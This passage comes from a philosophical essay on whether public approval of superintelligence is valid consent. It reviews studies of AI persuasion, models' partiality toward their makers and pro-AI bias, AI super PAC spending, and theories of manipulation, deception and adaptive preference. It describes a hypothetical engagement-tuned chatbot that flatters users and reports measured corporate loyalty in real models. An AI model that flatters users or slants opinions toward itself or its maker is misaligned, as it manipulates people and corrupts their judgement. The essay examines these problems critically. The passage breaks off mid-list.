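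The same study tested behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

People may change their views less on matters they have already heard a lot about. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports an American experiment before the 2024 election in which a chatbot moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points out of 100, in conversations of about six minutes. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. Superintelligence is probably more like an unfamiliar policy than a famous candidate, which would make people's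 views on it easier to change.

None of these results yet shows what percentage of the public changed sides. A shift of 13 points on an agreement scale means that people agreed more on average. If everyone starts at 45, that shift turns mild opponents into mild supporters, but if half start at 5 and the other half at 90, it may not change anyone's vote. In the 2026 study, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. This before-and-after figure doesn't isolate the AI's effect, but in a controlled comparison, the share of opponents converted was 16.5 percentage points higher with the AI than with human persuaders.

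### Influence without an argument

The company's assistants in schools and clinics could affect opinion without arguing for superintelligence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

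*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of tool, suggests how this might work, though it doesn't claim to have strictly proved cause and effect. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they could only consider the ones the assistant offered. If this account is right, a person could endorse every sentence she wrote and still have a narrower view of the options than if she had written without the assistant.

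It therefore matters whether ordinary assistants favour AI or the companies that make them. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly rank AI first when asked for recommendations in several fields. When a student asks what to study, an assistant that nobody designed to promote anything might recommend AI.

Finke and Casper (2026) ran the most careful test of whether models favour the company that made them, in *Corporate Loyalty*. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable the answers were. A favourable answer could simply mean that a model is always polite or that a story isn't very damaging. So they checked whether each company's models gave more favourable answers about that company's stories than expected, given those models' answers about other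 stories and other models' answers about the same stories.

On a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (complete partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. All four results were highly statistically significant. Finke and Casper found no comparable evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one of the most partial answers, a DeepSeek model said that an allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was no reason for more regulation, because the allegation came from a competitor. The newest models from the four companies were the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended their models to be partial.

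Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models gave a higher probability that language models will lead to AGI by 2035 when a post they were assessing tagged their own maker. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower for Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had been given, even when that identity was false. Some of the loyalty may therefore come from telling a model who made it, which companies routinely do.

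All of this concerns what models write, and a biased answer might not persuade anyone. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, models from six companies changed people's opinions to a similar extent and in a similar direction. That is mildly reassuring about loyalty to particular makers, but less so about a general lean towards AI, because comparing the models with each other wouldn't reveal a lean they all shared.

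### Experiments on opinions about AI

In that experiment, the researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and gave them no side to argue. Half of the twelve topics concerned chatbots themselves, such as whether they should be predictable and inoffensive by default. On these topics, people's answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in either direction, so it isn't a net effect, and people's answers vary anyway when they are asked the same question twice. The net changes tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions.

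Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closest to testing the company's films in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. A message about one benefit can therefore change opinions on how strictly to govern AI in general, even though it contains no argument about regulation.

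*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed regulations. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. A persuader would face these preferences, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show how far a persuader could change them.

We searched for experiments on approval of superintelligence itself and found none. Any estimate of how far a company could raise that approval is therefore extrapolated from other topics, so anyone judging public approval should be suspicious of confident figures from either side.

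### Campaigns with known budgets

The company's campaign is hypothetical, but the AI industry does spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First Action, which favours more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

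*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a New York state legislator and who lost. Anthropic had given millions to a nonprofit connected with Public First on condition that the money didn't go to elections, so the totals raised overstate what was available for campaigning.

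This spending shows that companies and investors think political influence is worth buying, but not that they changed anyone's opinion of AI. Much of it may not have been meant to. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as the economy and immigration, possibly without mentioning AI. But Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* reports that an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has argued about policy directly, opposing state regulation and urging Congress to override state AI laws.

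The election results don't measure the super PACs' effect either, because nobody observed how the candidates would have done without the spending. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers attributed the retreat to public hostility towards AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed then lost. Bores might have lost his primary without the super PACs' spending, and the defeated Republicans might have done even worse without it.

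The rivalry between the groups also complicates the counterfactual. Public First started some months after Leading the Future, to counter it, and might not have existed otherwise. A judge who removes an asker's campaign from the counterfactual but keeps the opposition it provoked will underestimate counterfactual support and blame the asker for too large a change.

### From a laboratory to an electorate

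A rough formula shows how far a laboratory effect is from an effect on a country:

effect on the public ≈ share of people reached × effect on each person reached × share of the effect that lasts

If one adult in ten had a single conversation like those in the 2026 study, the average shift across the public would be about 1.3 points on the agreement scale at first and 0.2 points some months later. Even if every adult had the conversation, the lasting shift would be about 2 points. Based on these numbers, a company would struggle to double its approval with chatbots alone.

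But the company's assistants are in front of people every day for eight years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If each conversation only renews a fading shift, regular use might keep the shift near its immediate size of 13 points. If people get bored of the arguments, regular use might do much less. Multiplying 2 points by a thousand conversations would not give the total effect, because the scale ends at 100 and the most persuadable people move first.

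It is also uncertain how many people this kind of persuasion would reach. The participants in these studies were paid, and the typical persuasive conversation in 2026 lasted 14 minutes. Few people would volunteer for such a conversation with a company's chatbot, and those who did might already like the company. But someone who needs the assistant to do her homework or book a doctor's appointment will use it whether or not she is interested in politics.

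Laboratory participants also hear only one side, while a company with opponents has to persuade people who have heard both. If each side has an equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out, though a company that supplies the assistant has some control over whether people hear the other side. Participants in the 2026 study weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings before such conversations, including one that explained the model's motives, and reports that the intervention helps. People who know that an assistant's maker wants their approval may therefore be harder to persuade than the headline results suggest.

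Laboratory experiments can establish that a method of influence works, and roughly how strongly, but they can't establish how much support a whole country would have shown without the campaign. To estimate that, a judge has to compare places or people within the country that the campaign reached with similar ones that it didn't.

### Calculating the company's share

Suppose more exact polling shows that approval was 34% when the company's campaign began and 62% eight years later. Suppose too that the legislature had barred the company from advertising, funding institutes or supplying assistants below cost in a few randomly chosen districts. An independent pollster asked the same neutral question everywhere. The excluded districts are too small to noticeably affect the national figure.

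| | Before | Eight years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the campaign | 34% | 62% | +28 points |
| Districts without it | 34% | 44% | +10 points |
| Difference | 0 | 18 points | 18 points |

Approval rose by 10 points where the company did nothing, so 10 points of the 28-point rise would have happened anyway. The company caused the other 18, so counterfactual support is 62 minus 18, or 44%. If the threshold is 60%, the plan passes only because of the company's influence.

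The judge doesn't need to be sure of the 18-point estimate. Approval is only 2 points above the threshold, so any effect larger than 2 points decided the outcome. If the true effect were anywhere between 12 and 24 points, counterfactual support would be between 38% and 50%, still below the threshold. If approval had been 80%, an effect of 18 points would leave counterfactual support at 62%, and the plan would have passed without the company's help.

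The comparison could be wrong in either direction. National films would reach the excluded districts too, raising approval there and making the company's effect look smaller than it was. But people in those districts might resent missing out on cheap assistants, which would lower approval and make the effect look larger. In practice there would seldom be a lottery, so a judge would probably have to compare towns that got the assistants early with towns that got them late, and the company may have started with the towns that liked it best. The judge could check whether opinion in the two groups of towns was moving in parallel before the assistants arrived.

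The 18 points are also a net figure. The campaign may have put some people off, in which case it won over more than 18 in every 100. Based on the percentages alone, the number won over could be anywhere from 18 to 56 in every 100. So at least 18 of every 62 people who now approve, or 29%, wouldn't have done so without the campaign. We can't tell from the comparison who they are, so a judge can't take their answers out of the count.

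## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation

In the worked example, the company's campaign raised approval by 18 points. The increase alone is no reason to discount the public's answers, because honest lectures might have raised approval just as much, and hearing a good argument doesn't make anyone's opinion less valid. A critic has to object to how the company changed people's minds, and the usual objection is that it manipulated them.

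Philosophers generally use "manipulation" for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but plenty of harmless influence fits that description too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A smart suit is hardly evidence of what a candidate is like day to day, yet it would be odd to call the candidate manipulative for wearing one.

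### Four messages from a developer

The company in the example tells no lies, which makes it a hard case for the critic. Suppose a second, less careful developer wants the same approval and puts out four messages.

- The leaflet lists six things the developer's AI has done for hospitals and farms, all of them true. It doesn't mention that people might lose control of superintelligence, which the developer's own safety staff consider a serious risk.
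- The cure advertisement says that superintelligence will cure most cancers within five years. The developer's scientists think it could help a great deal, but none of them would put a date on it.
- The rival film shows a darkened city, sirens and the flag of a rival country, and ends with the words "They won't wait." The rival does have a programme, but the developer has no idea how advanced it is.
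- The chatbot is the developer's ordinary assistant. Engineers tuned it to keep users coming back, and as a result it agrees with nearly everything they say. A user who mentions that she is warming to superintelligence hears that she has thought about it more clearly than most people.

The developer tested dozens of versions of the first three messages and used the ones that raised approval most, but nobody planned the chatbot's effect on opinion. The chatbot flatters both supporters and opponents of superintelligence, so it may make both more certain of their views without raising approval.

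### Getting round a person's reasoning

Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but taken literally, this definition is too narrow. It covers only influence that changes what someone does without any input from her deliberation. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making you buy a drink, but hardly anything else would. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about it first, so the definition wouldn't count the guilt trip as manipulation.

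Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition fits framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a patient who responds to the wording doesn't normally know it.

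The counterexamples are influences that everyone can see. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that you can know someone is working on your guilt and still feel guilty and give in. A defender of the definition could reply that open guilt trips are a form of coercion, or that a manipulator only has to try to hide what he is doing. Neither reply works for a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, because they can easily refuse and he is hiding nothing.

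None of the four messages literally bypasses reason, since people think about all of them. The cure advertisement is hidden influence, because readers can't easily find out what the developer's scientists believe. So is the chatbot, if users take its agreement for an honest assessment. The film isn't, because anyone who hears the sirens knows that somebody is trying to frighten them. The leaflet is harder to classify. Readers can see that it is publicity, and they can easily discover what it left out if newspapers regularly cover the risk of losing control. Without such coverage, it might count as hidden influence.

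If every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, the film would qualify, but so would graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and most appeals to imagine yourself in someone else's place.

### Trickery

Other accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to each. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

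Shakespeare's Iago fits this account best. He plants a handkerchief to make Othello suspect his innocent wife, and Othello ends up with a false belief and murderous jealousy. Peer pressure is the counterexample, because a boy who starts smoking so that his friends won't drop him may understand the situation perfectly.

Some defenders of the account say the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others say it only has to be faulty in fact. The cure advertisement is trickery on both versions if the people who approved it knew what the scientists thought. If the chief executive believed in the five-year cure and nobody told him otherwise, it is trickery only on the second version. The chatbot's flattery also gives users too high an opinion of their own reasoning, though nobody intended that.

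Noggle's standard for attention matters most for the leaflet. A reader who is thinking about crop yields isn't thinking about loss of control, which is more relevant to the decision, so true statements can amount to trickery. The film is harder to judge because whether it causes too much fear depends on how close the rival is and how bad it would be to come second. Those questions are part of what the public has to decide, so a judge who calls the film trickery has already taken a side on them.

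### Pressure

In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. They call this manipulation and place it between persuasion and force. On this account, manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. That fits nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but not Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one way of manipulating people.

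The account applies to none of the four messages as described. The film comes closest, but it warns of harm another country would inflict, whereas the doctor threatens a consequence he would impose himself. If the film ended with "Whose side are you on?", it would threaten doubters with disgrace, and the account would apply. The first company's strategy of making daily life awkward without its products looks more like pressure than any of the messages, but it works by changing people's options.

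### Hybrids and indifference

An obvious definition of manipulation is that it is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow took roughly this view in 1978, defining it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers both Iago and the nagging teenager, but it doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle has more recently answered that both induce mistakes. Trickery makes the victim believe or feel something mistaken, and pressure makes her act against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He thinks influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees, and that much manipulation is harmless because it helps people get along.

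Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that a manipulator chooses his method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar wants you to believe something false.

This account best handles a case that Jongepier and Klenk take from Moti Gorin. A politician discovers that her voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she doesn't care about it herself. The voters reasoned well and reached a sensible conclusion, so trickery doesn't explain what was wrong. Klenk's account can explain it, because the politician offered the arguments only to get elected.

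The interview suit is a problem for Klenk because people choose suits for their effect too. His account also seems to cover a lot of ordinary politics. Groups that want AI regulated also test their messages, and by his account, a group that picks an argument purely because it tested well is manipulating voters, even if the argument is sound. One could accept that conclusion, but then a charge of manipulation wouldn't do much to discredit an approval.

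All four messages count as manipulation on Klenk's account. But the same leaflet wouldn't count if the developer had picked its six facts because it thought readers needed them. A judge therefore can't tell from the leaflet alone whether it was manipulative and would need the developer's internal records.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The chatbot raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says she is sorry for manipulating you but didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds strange because we normally assume that manipulators mean to influence people. But Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this.

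The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several options for software, including that it can manipulate because manipulation needs no intent, or that it can't because intent is required. A more appealing option is to blame designers who took too little care. This fits the developer's case, since its engineers rewarded the chatbot for return visits and never checked what it was doing to get them.

Klenk also treats whether someone manipulated and whether the other person is a victim of manipulation as separate questions. He thinks behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. If Iago were a robot without intentions, Othello's beliefs would have the same defect. The chatbot's users could therefore have a complaint even if the chatbot intends nothing, but they would have to identify the injustice. The strongest candidate would be that the developer sold them a flattering chatbot as a candid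 one.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows which messages count as manipulation on each account.

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | No, if the risks are easy to look up | Yes, by misdirecting attention | No | Yes |
| Cure advertisement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival film | No | Only if the fear is excessive | No, unless it shames doubters | Yes |
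| Agreeing chatbot | Yes, if users don't know about the tuning | Only if trickery needs no intent | No | Yes |

The four accounts differ on every message, so a judge who reports only that the developer "manipulated the public" tells people little. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, suggests that for practical purposes it is better to name the feature that prompted the charge and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For example, people can check a finding that the developer gave a date its own scientists wouldn't give, whichever account they prefer.

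### The defence that some framing is unavoidable

The developer might defend its leaflet by saying that every leaflet leaves something out. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges (subtle changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without coercion) argue that because some framing is unavoidable, deliberate framing isn't manipulative.

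The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this deliberate bump.

The example works better against the developer than against the surgeon. Jones could have left his rival alone, but a surgeon who knows about framing effects can't choose her words without knowing what each version tends to do. She can still give both figures, or choose between them for some reason other than the answer she wants. The developer had to select some facts, but it used whichever version raised approval most. It could have printed the risk of losing control next to the benefits, or let an independent body choose the contents.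 One could ask whether the developer would have printed the same six facts if its tests had shown that they lowered approval.

### Whether manipulation voids consent

In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum distinguish three kinds of manipulation. They argue that manipulation always disrespects a person's autonomy, but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates her consent.

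Deceptive manipulation is lying about facts relevant to the decision. For example, Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape, knowing that it isn't, and she pays $100 for it. She agreed to buy a working bicycle, so her consent is invalid.

Motivational manipulation makes someone act on a desire that she wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, a Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting his society but feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. Mandava and Millum think her consent is valid, and that she can't legitimately take the money back later, because she knew what she was giving and to whom, and could have left.

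In circumstantial manipulation, the manipulator wrongfully changes the other person's options. For example, Peter deliberately leaves his wallet at home and invites John to an expensive restaurant, where John pays for both of them to avoid a scene. Peter deceived John about the evening, but when the bill comes, John understands what he is agreeing to pay for.

Mandava and Millum accept that consent is invalid if someone else controls the decision. They take their standard of control from coercion, where a threat invalidates consent if it leaves no reasonable alternative to complying. The flower doesn't meet that standard. They think a research team wouldn't meet it either if it asked enthusiastic mothers to speak first at a recruitment meeting for a vaccine trial, knowing that others would follow. The team would be disrespecting the other mothers, but those mothers' consent could still be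 valid.

Faden and Beauchamp hold a broader view. They require a decision to be substantially free of other people's control, and they think some manipulation removes that freedom even without lies. Mandava and Millum object that Faden and Beauchamp never say which manipulation does this. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, goes further than Faden and Beauchamp. Responding to a paper that defended using framing and social norms to recruit trial volunteers who aren't especially vulnerable, he called the idea an affront to voluntariness.

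The narrow view is easier to apply, since a judge can usually establish whether a statement was false. But the flower example makes this view look better than it is, because so little is at stake. If the flower had led the woman to promise a kidney, a surgeon who knew the story would surely want to ask her again. Since consent can carry partial weight, the best conclusion may be that manipulation without lies weakens consent without voiding it, and that this matters more as the stakes rise. Approving superintelligence is more like promising a kidney than making a small donation. If people approved of it out of fear after watching the rival film, their approval counts for something, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible step.

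Even if manipulation is sometimes justified, it doesn't produce consent. Most people would excuse an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but the interrogator doesn't claim that the terrorist consented. Similarly, a developer who thinks that future cures justify manipulating the public should defend its plan by pointing to the cures, and it can't also present the poll result as permission.

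### When a false belief spoils a yes

On both the narrow and the broad view, the cure advertisement is the most serious of the four messages. But philosophers disagree about why deception undermines consent, which affects what a judge should investigate. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* contrasts duty-first and awareness-first accounts.

A duty-first account begins with what the asker owes the person whose consent it wants, including a duty not to deceive her in certain ways. If the asker breaks such a duty, her consent is invalid. So the source of a false belief matters, as most people think it should. It is hard to decide which duties invalidate consent when broken. Dougherty notes that sellers may use some "puffery" about their goods without invalidating the sale, and the developer would no doubt describe its advertisement that way. But even sellers may not deceive customers about critical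 features, and medical researchers have much stricter duties of disclosure. The public is more like a trial volunteer than a shopper, because a shopper can buy from someone else.

An awareness-first account begins with what a person must know to consent. It can then explain why those who seek consent have duties of disclosure, since disclosure helps people learn what they must know. Its drawback is that the source of a mistake makes no difference to whether consent is valid. Suppose one voter believes in the five-year cure because of the advertisement and another because of a novel. If consent requires knowing that nobody can say when the cure will arrive, neither voter has validly consented, even though nobody deceived the second.

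The knowledge test in the specification for the company's plan is an awareness-first rule, which a pollster can check in an afternoon. A duty-first rule is harder to check because someone has to trace people's beliefs back to the developer. Dougherty thinks both accounts could be right, since deception may undermine consent in more than one way.

Either account also needs a rule for which false beliefs matter. English and American law traditionally distinguishes fraud in the factum, a lie about the nature of the act, from fraud in the inducement, a lie about anything else. The cure advertisement would probably be fraud in the inducement, because people knew they were approving superintelligence but were misled about what they would get from it. A lie about whether anyone could switch it off might be fraud in the factum. Critics object that nobody has a principled way of deciding what belongs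 in the description of the act. For example, a voter could insist that she approved a machine that would cure cancer by a certain date, and that nobody was offering such a machine.

In earlier work on sexual consent, Dougherty proposed that consent is invalid if the person was deceived about any deal-breaker, meaning a feature that makes them unwilling to consent. His explanation is that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept his conclusion but think the explanation also rules out valid consent. They discuss a case in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty's explanation implies that her consent is invalid, which seems wrong when nobody lied to her.

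According to Bromwich and Millum, Dougherty confuses two requirements of consent, disclosure (what the asker must tell the other person) and understanding (what that person must grasp). They argue that lies undermine consent by violating the disclosure requirement. If an asker knows a fact that would change the answer, has reason to think it would, and lies about it, she controls the decision much as she would with a threat. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she had no such control.

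By this test, the cure advertisement invalidates the consent of anyone who would otherwise have refused. The developer knew that its scientists wouldn't give a date, and if its tests showed that the date won people over, it had reason to think the date was decisive. How we judge the leaflet depends on its title. Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. She doesn't lie, but she deceives the patient, who naturally assumes the list is complete. The title *What superintelligence will mean for you* similarly suggests that the leaflet is complete, while *Six things our AI has done* doesn't.

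Neil Manson thinks deception undermines consent by degrees. If a slight change in circumstances would have made someone indifferent to the hidden fact, he regards that fact as a weak deal-breaker and thinks her consent may survive the lie. Bromwich and Millum answer that the deceiver still controlled her actual decision, even if it could easily have gone the other way. The disagreement matters in a close vote, because an advertisement is likely to win over people who were nearly undecided. Manson might accept many of their approvals, whereas Bromwich and Millum would discount them.

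### What the public thinks of deceived consent

Most Americans seem to think that consent obtained by deception is still consent. Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) reports five studies of US adults recruited online. Participants read short stories in which one person tricks another into agreeing to something they would otherwise refuse, then judged whether the deceived person had consented. The stories covered sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. In more than two dozen of them, large majorities said the deceived person had given valid consent.

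Participants might have meant only that she said yes. To test this, Sommers compared deceived agreement with no agreement, and then with agreement obtained by coercion or from someone incapable of deciding. Participants largely thought coercion and incapacity made consent invalid, but they regarded deceived agreement as a real waiver of the person's rights. Their disagreement with philosophers is therefore about more than the meaning of the word "consent".

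In the last two studies, people judged that lies about the nature of an activity undermined consent in a way that lies about side issues didn't. This resembles the legal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement, which scholars have heavily criticised. A follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023), used two linguistic tests to measure what people consider essential to an act. Only one test predicted their judgements about consent, so the explanation that these judgements depend on what people consider essential is less secure than the original finding.

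The developer might welcome these results. If people treat the cure claim as a lie about a side benefit, most might say that voters who believed it had still consented. That is an extrapolation, since Sommers's stories were about individuals, not about a public approving a technology.

Even if it is correct, it wouldn't justify relying on the approval. Sommers herself says that surveys show what people think, not necessarily what is morally right or what the law should be. There is also evidence that lay judgements in this area are unreliable. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that telling consumers about laws against deception changed their views of contracts induced by fraud, but didn't fully overcome their sense that the written contract is final. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, approached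 209 people with a highly intrusive request. They argue that outside observers tend to underestimate how much pressure others feel to comply.

Lay judgements are more useful for predicting how deceived people will behave. Sommers suggests that victims of deception may not complain, because they believe they gave valid consent. If the public learned that the five-year date was false and hardly anyone protested, the developer couldn't treat the silence as proof that the approval was sound.

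### Discounting an approval figure

Suppose that 62% of people approve of the developer's plan and that the threshold is 60%. A pollster tells a random half of a new sample that nobody can say when superintelligence would cure cancer, if ever. In that half, 57% approve, compared with 62% in the other half. About 5 points of the approval therefore depend on a false belief.

On an awareness-first account, the judge would use 57%, and the plan would fail. On a duty-first account, the judge would also have to find out how many of the 5 points came from the advertisement. If the belief is almost as common where the advertisement never ran, the developer may be responsible for only 1 point. The judge would then use 61%, and the plan would pass. The judge should therefore choose the account, like the threshold, before seeing the results.

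It would also be better to correct the false claim without saying where it came from. If the pollster says that the developer spread it, approval may fall because people have stopped trusting the developer. The rival film contains no false statement to correct. A pollster could tell people that nobody outside the rival country knows how advanced its programme is, and see how many change their answer. But a judge who accepts Mandava and Millum's view would have no reason to remove those people from the count.

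## Deciding whether approval is an adaptation to limited options

The rival film ends with the words "They won't wait." A viewer who believes this may conclude that superintelligence will arrive whatever the public says, and may come to approve of it for that reason. She could have drawn the same conclusion from a newspaper, without anyone manipulating her. But being unavoidable doesn't make something good, and it isn't obvious that a company should count her approval as support.

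Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person holds it because the alternatives are, or seem, unavailable. They disagree about whether these preferences weaken consent and, if only some do, which ones.

### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable against the utilitarian idea of judging a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

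Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately change their own wants, which he called character planning. Someone who will never be able to afford a car, for example, might set out to become a keen cyclist. The fox's wants change without his noticing, because it is frustrating to want what you can't have. Elster also thought that the fox's kind of change typically makes the unavailable option seem worse, whereas character planning typically makes the available one seem better. In his view, the fox's kind of change undermines autonomy, but character planning need not.

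The contrast is not always clear. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people who consciously get rid of wants because their options have shrunk drastically. For example, a prisoner who knows he will never leave might work patiently at not wanting to. He changes his wants as deliberately as the cyclist does, but this hardly seems to make him more autonomous.

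Supporters who think superintelligence is inevitable have warmed to something they think they can't escape, unlike the fox, who turned against grapes he couldn't reach. The fox is more like an opponent who assumes that only the rich will get the cures and decides that longer lives are overrated. So a judge who looks for adaptation among supporters has to look for it among opponents too.

### Contentment as evidence

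The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live. People with little hope learn to enjoy small mercies and stop wanting what they will never get, so severe deprivation can look mild if researchers only ask people how they feel. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, even though widows there were an especially deprived group.

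Martha Nussbaum cites adaptation in arguing that every government should secure a list of capabilities for its citizens. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion, and who accepted this as the way things were. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, criticizes Nussbaum for relying on the idea of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it.

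Serene Khader gave a fuller account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work with deprived women. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and likely to change under better ones. Aid workers can apply the last criterion by offering a woman better conditions and seeing what she then wants. Khader also warns against assuming that a woman who accepts a bad arrangement has absorbed its values. The woman may eat less than her husband because she needs his family's protection, and she may know exactly what she is giving up.

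These writers were mostly concerned with welfare and justice rather than permission. A widow who wrongly says that her health is fine can still refuse to see a doctor, and a doctor who ignored her refusal would wrong her. Sen's argument therefore mainly limits what approval of superintelligence can show about people's welfare. If people approve because they have stopped hoping for anything else, a legislature can't infer that the plan would be good for them. Whether their approval permits the plan is a separate question.

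### Three people who say it is coming anyway

Enoch thinks that philosophers apply the word "adaptive" too loosely because they forget to specify which options a preference ranks. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she will never compose great music, and she takes up philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, her preferences haven't changed. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to prefer philosophy, so that she would choose it even if she could be a great composer.

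Turning down an option because it is harder to get than expected isn't adaptation either. If the fox could reach the grapes only by an exhausting climb, he might sensibly leave them and still believe that they are sweet. People can also adapt their feelings without adapting their preferences. Enoch cites Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomies, who are happier than they had expected to be and happier than patients with temporary ones, but would still rather not have a colostomy.

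Suppose that three people approve of the company's plan, and that each of them gives the reason that superintelligence is coming anyway.

- The translator used to hope that nobody would build it. After she became convinced that nobody could prevent it, the hope made her miserable, and over a couple of years she came round. She now says that she would want superintelligence even if the world could easily do without it.
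- The bus driver has read that anyone will soon be able to build superintelligence on a home computer, so no ban could work. Suppose this is false. He would back a ban if he thought that governments could enforce it.
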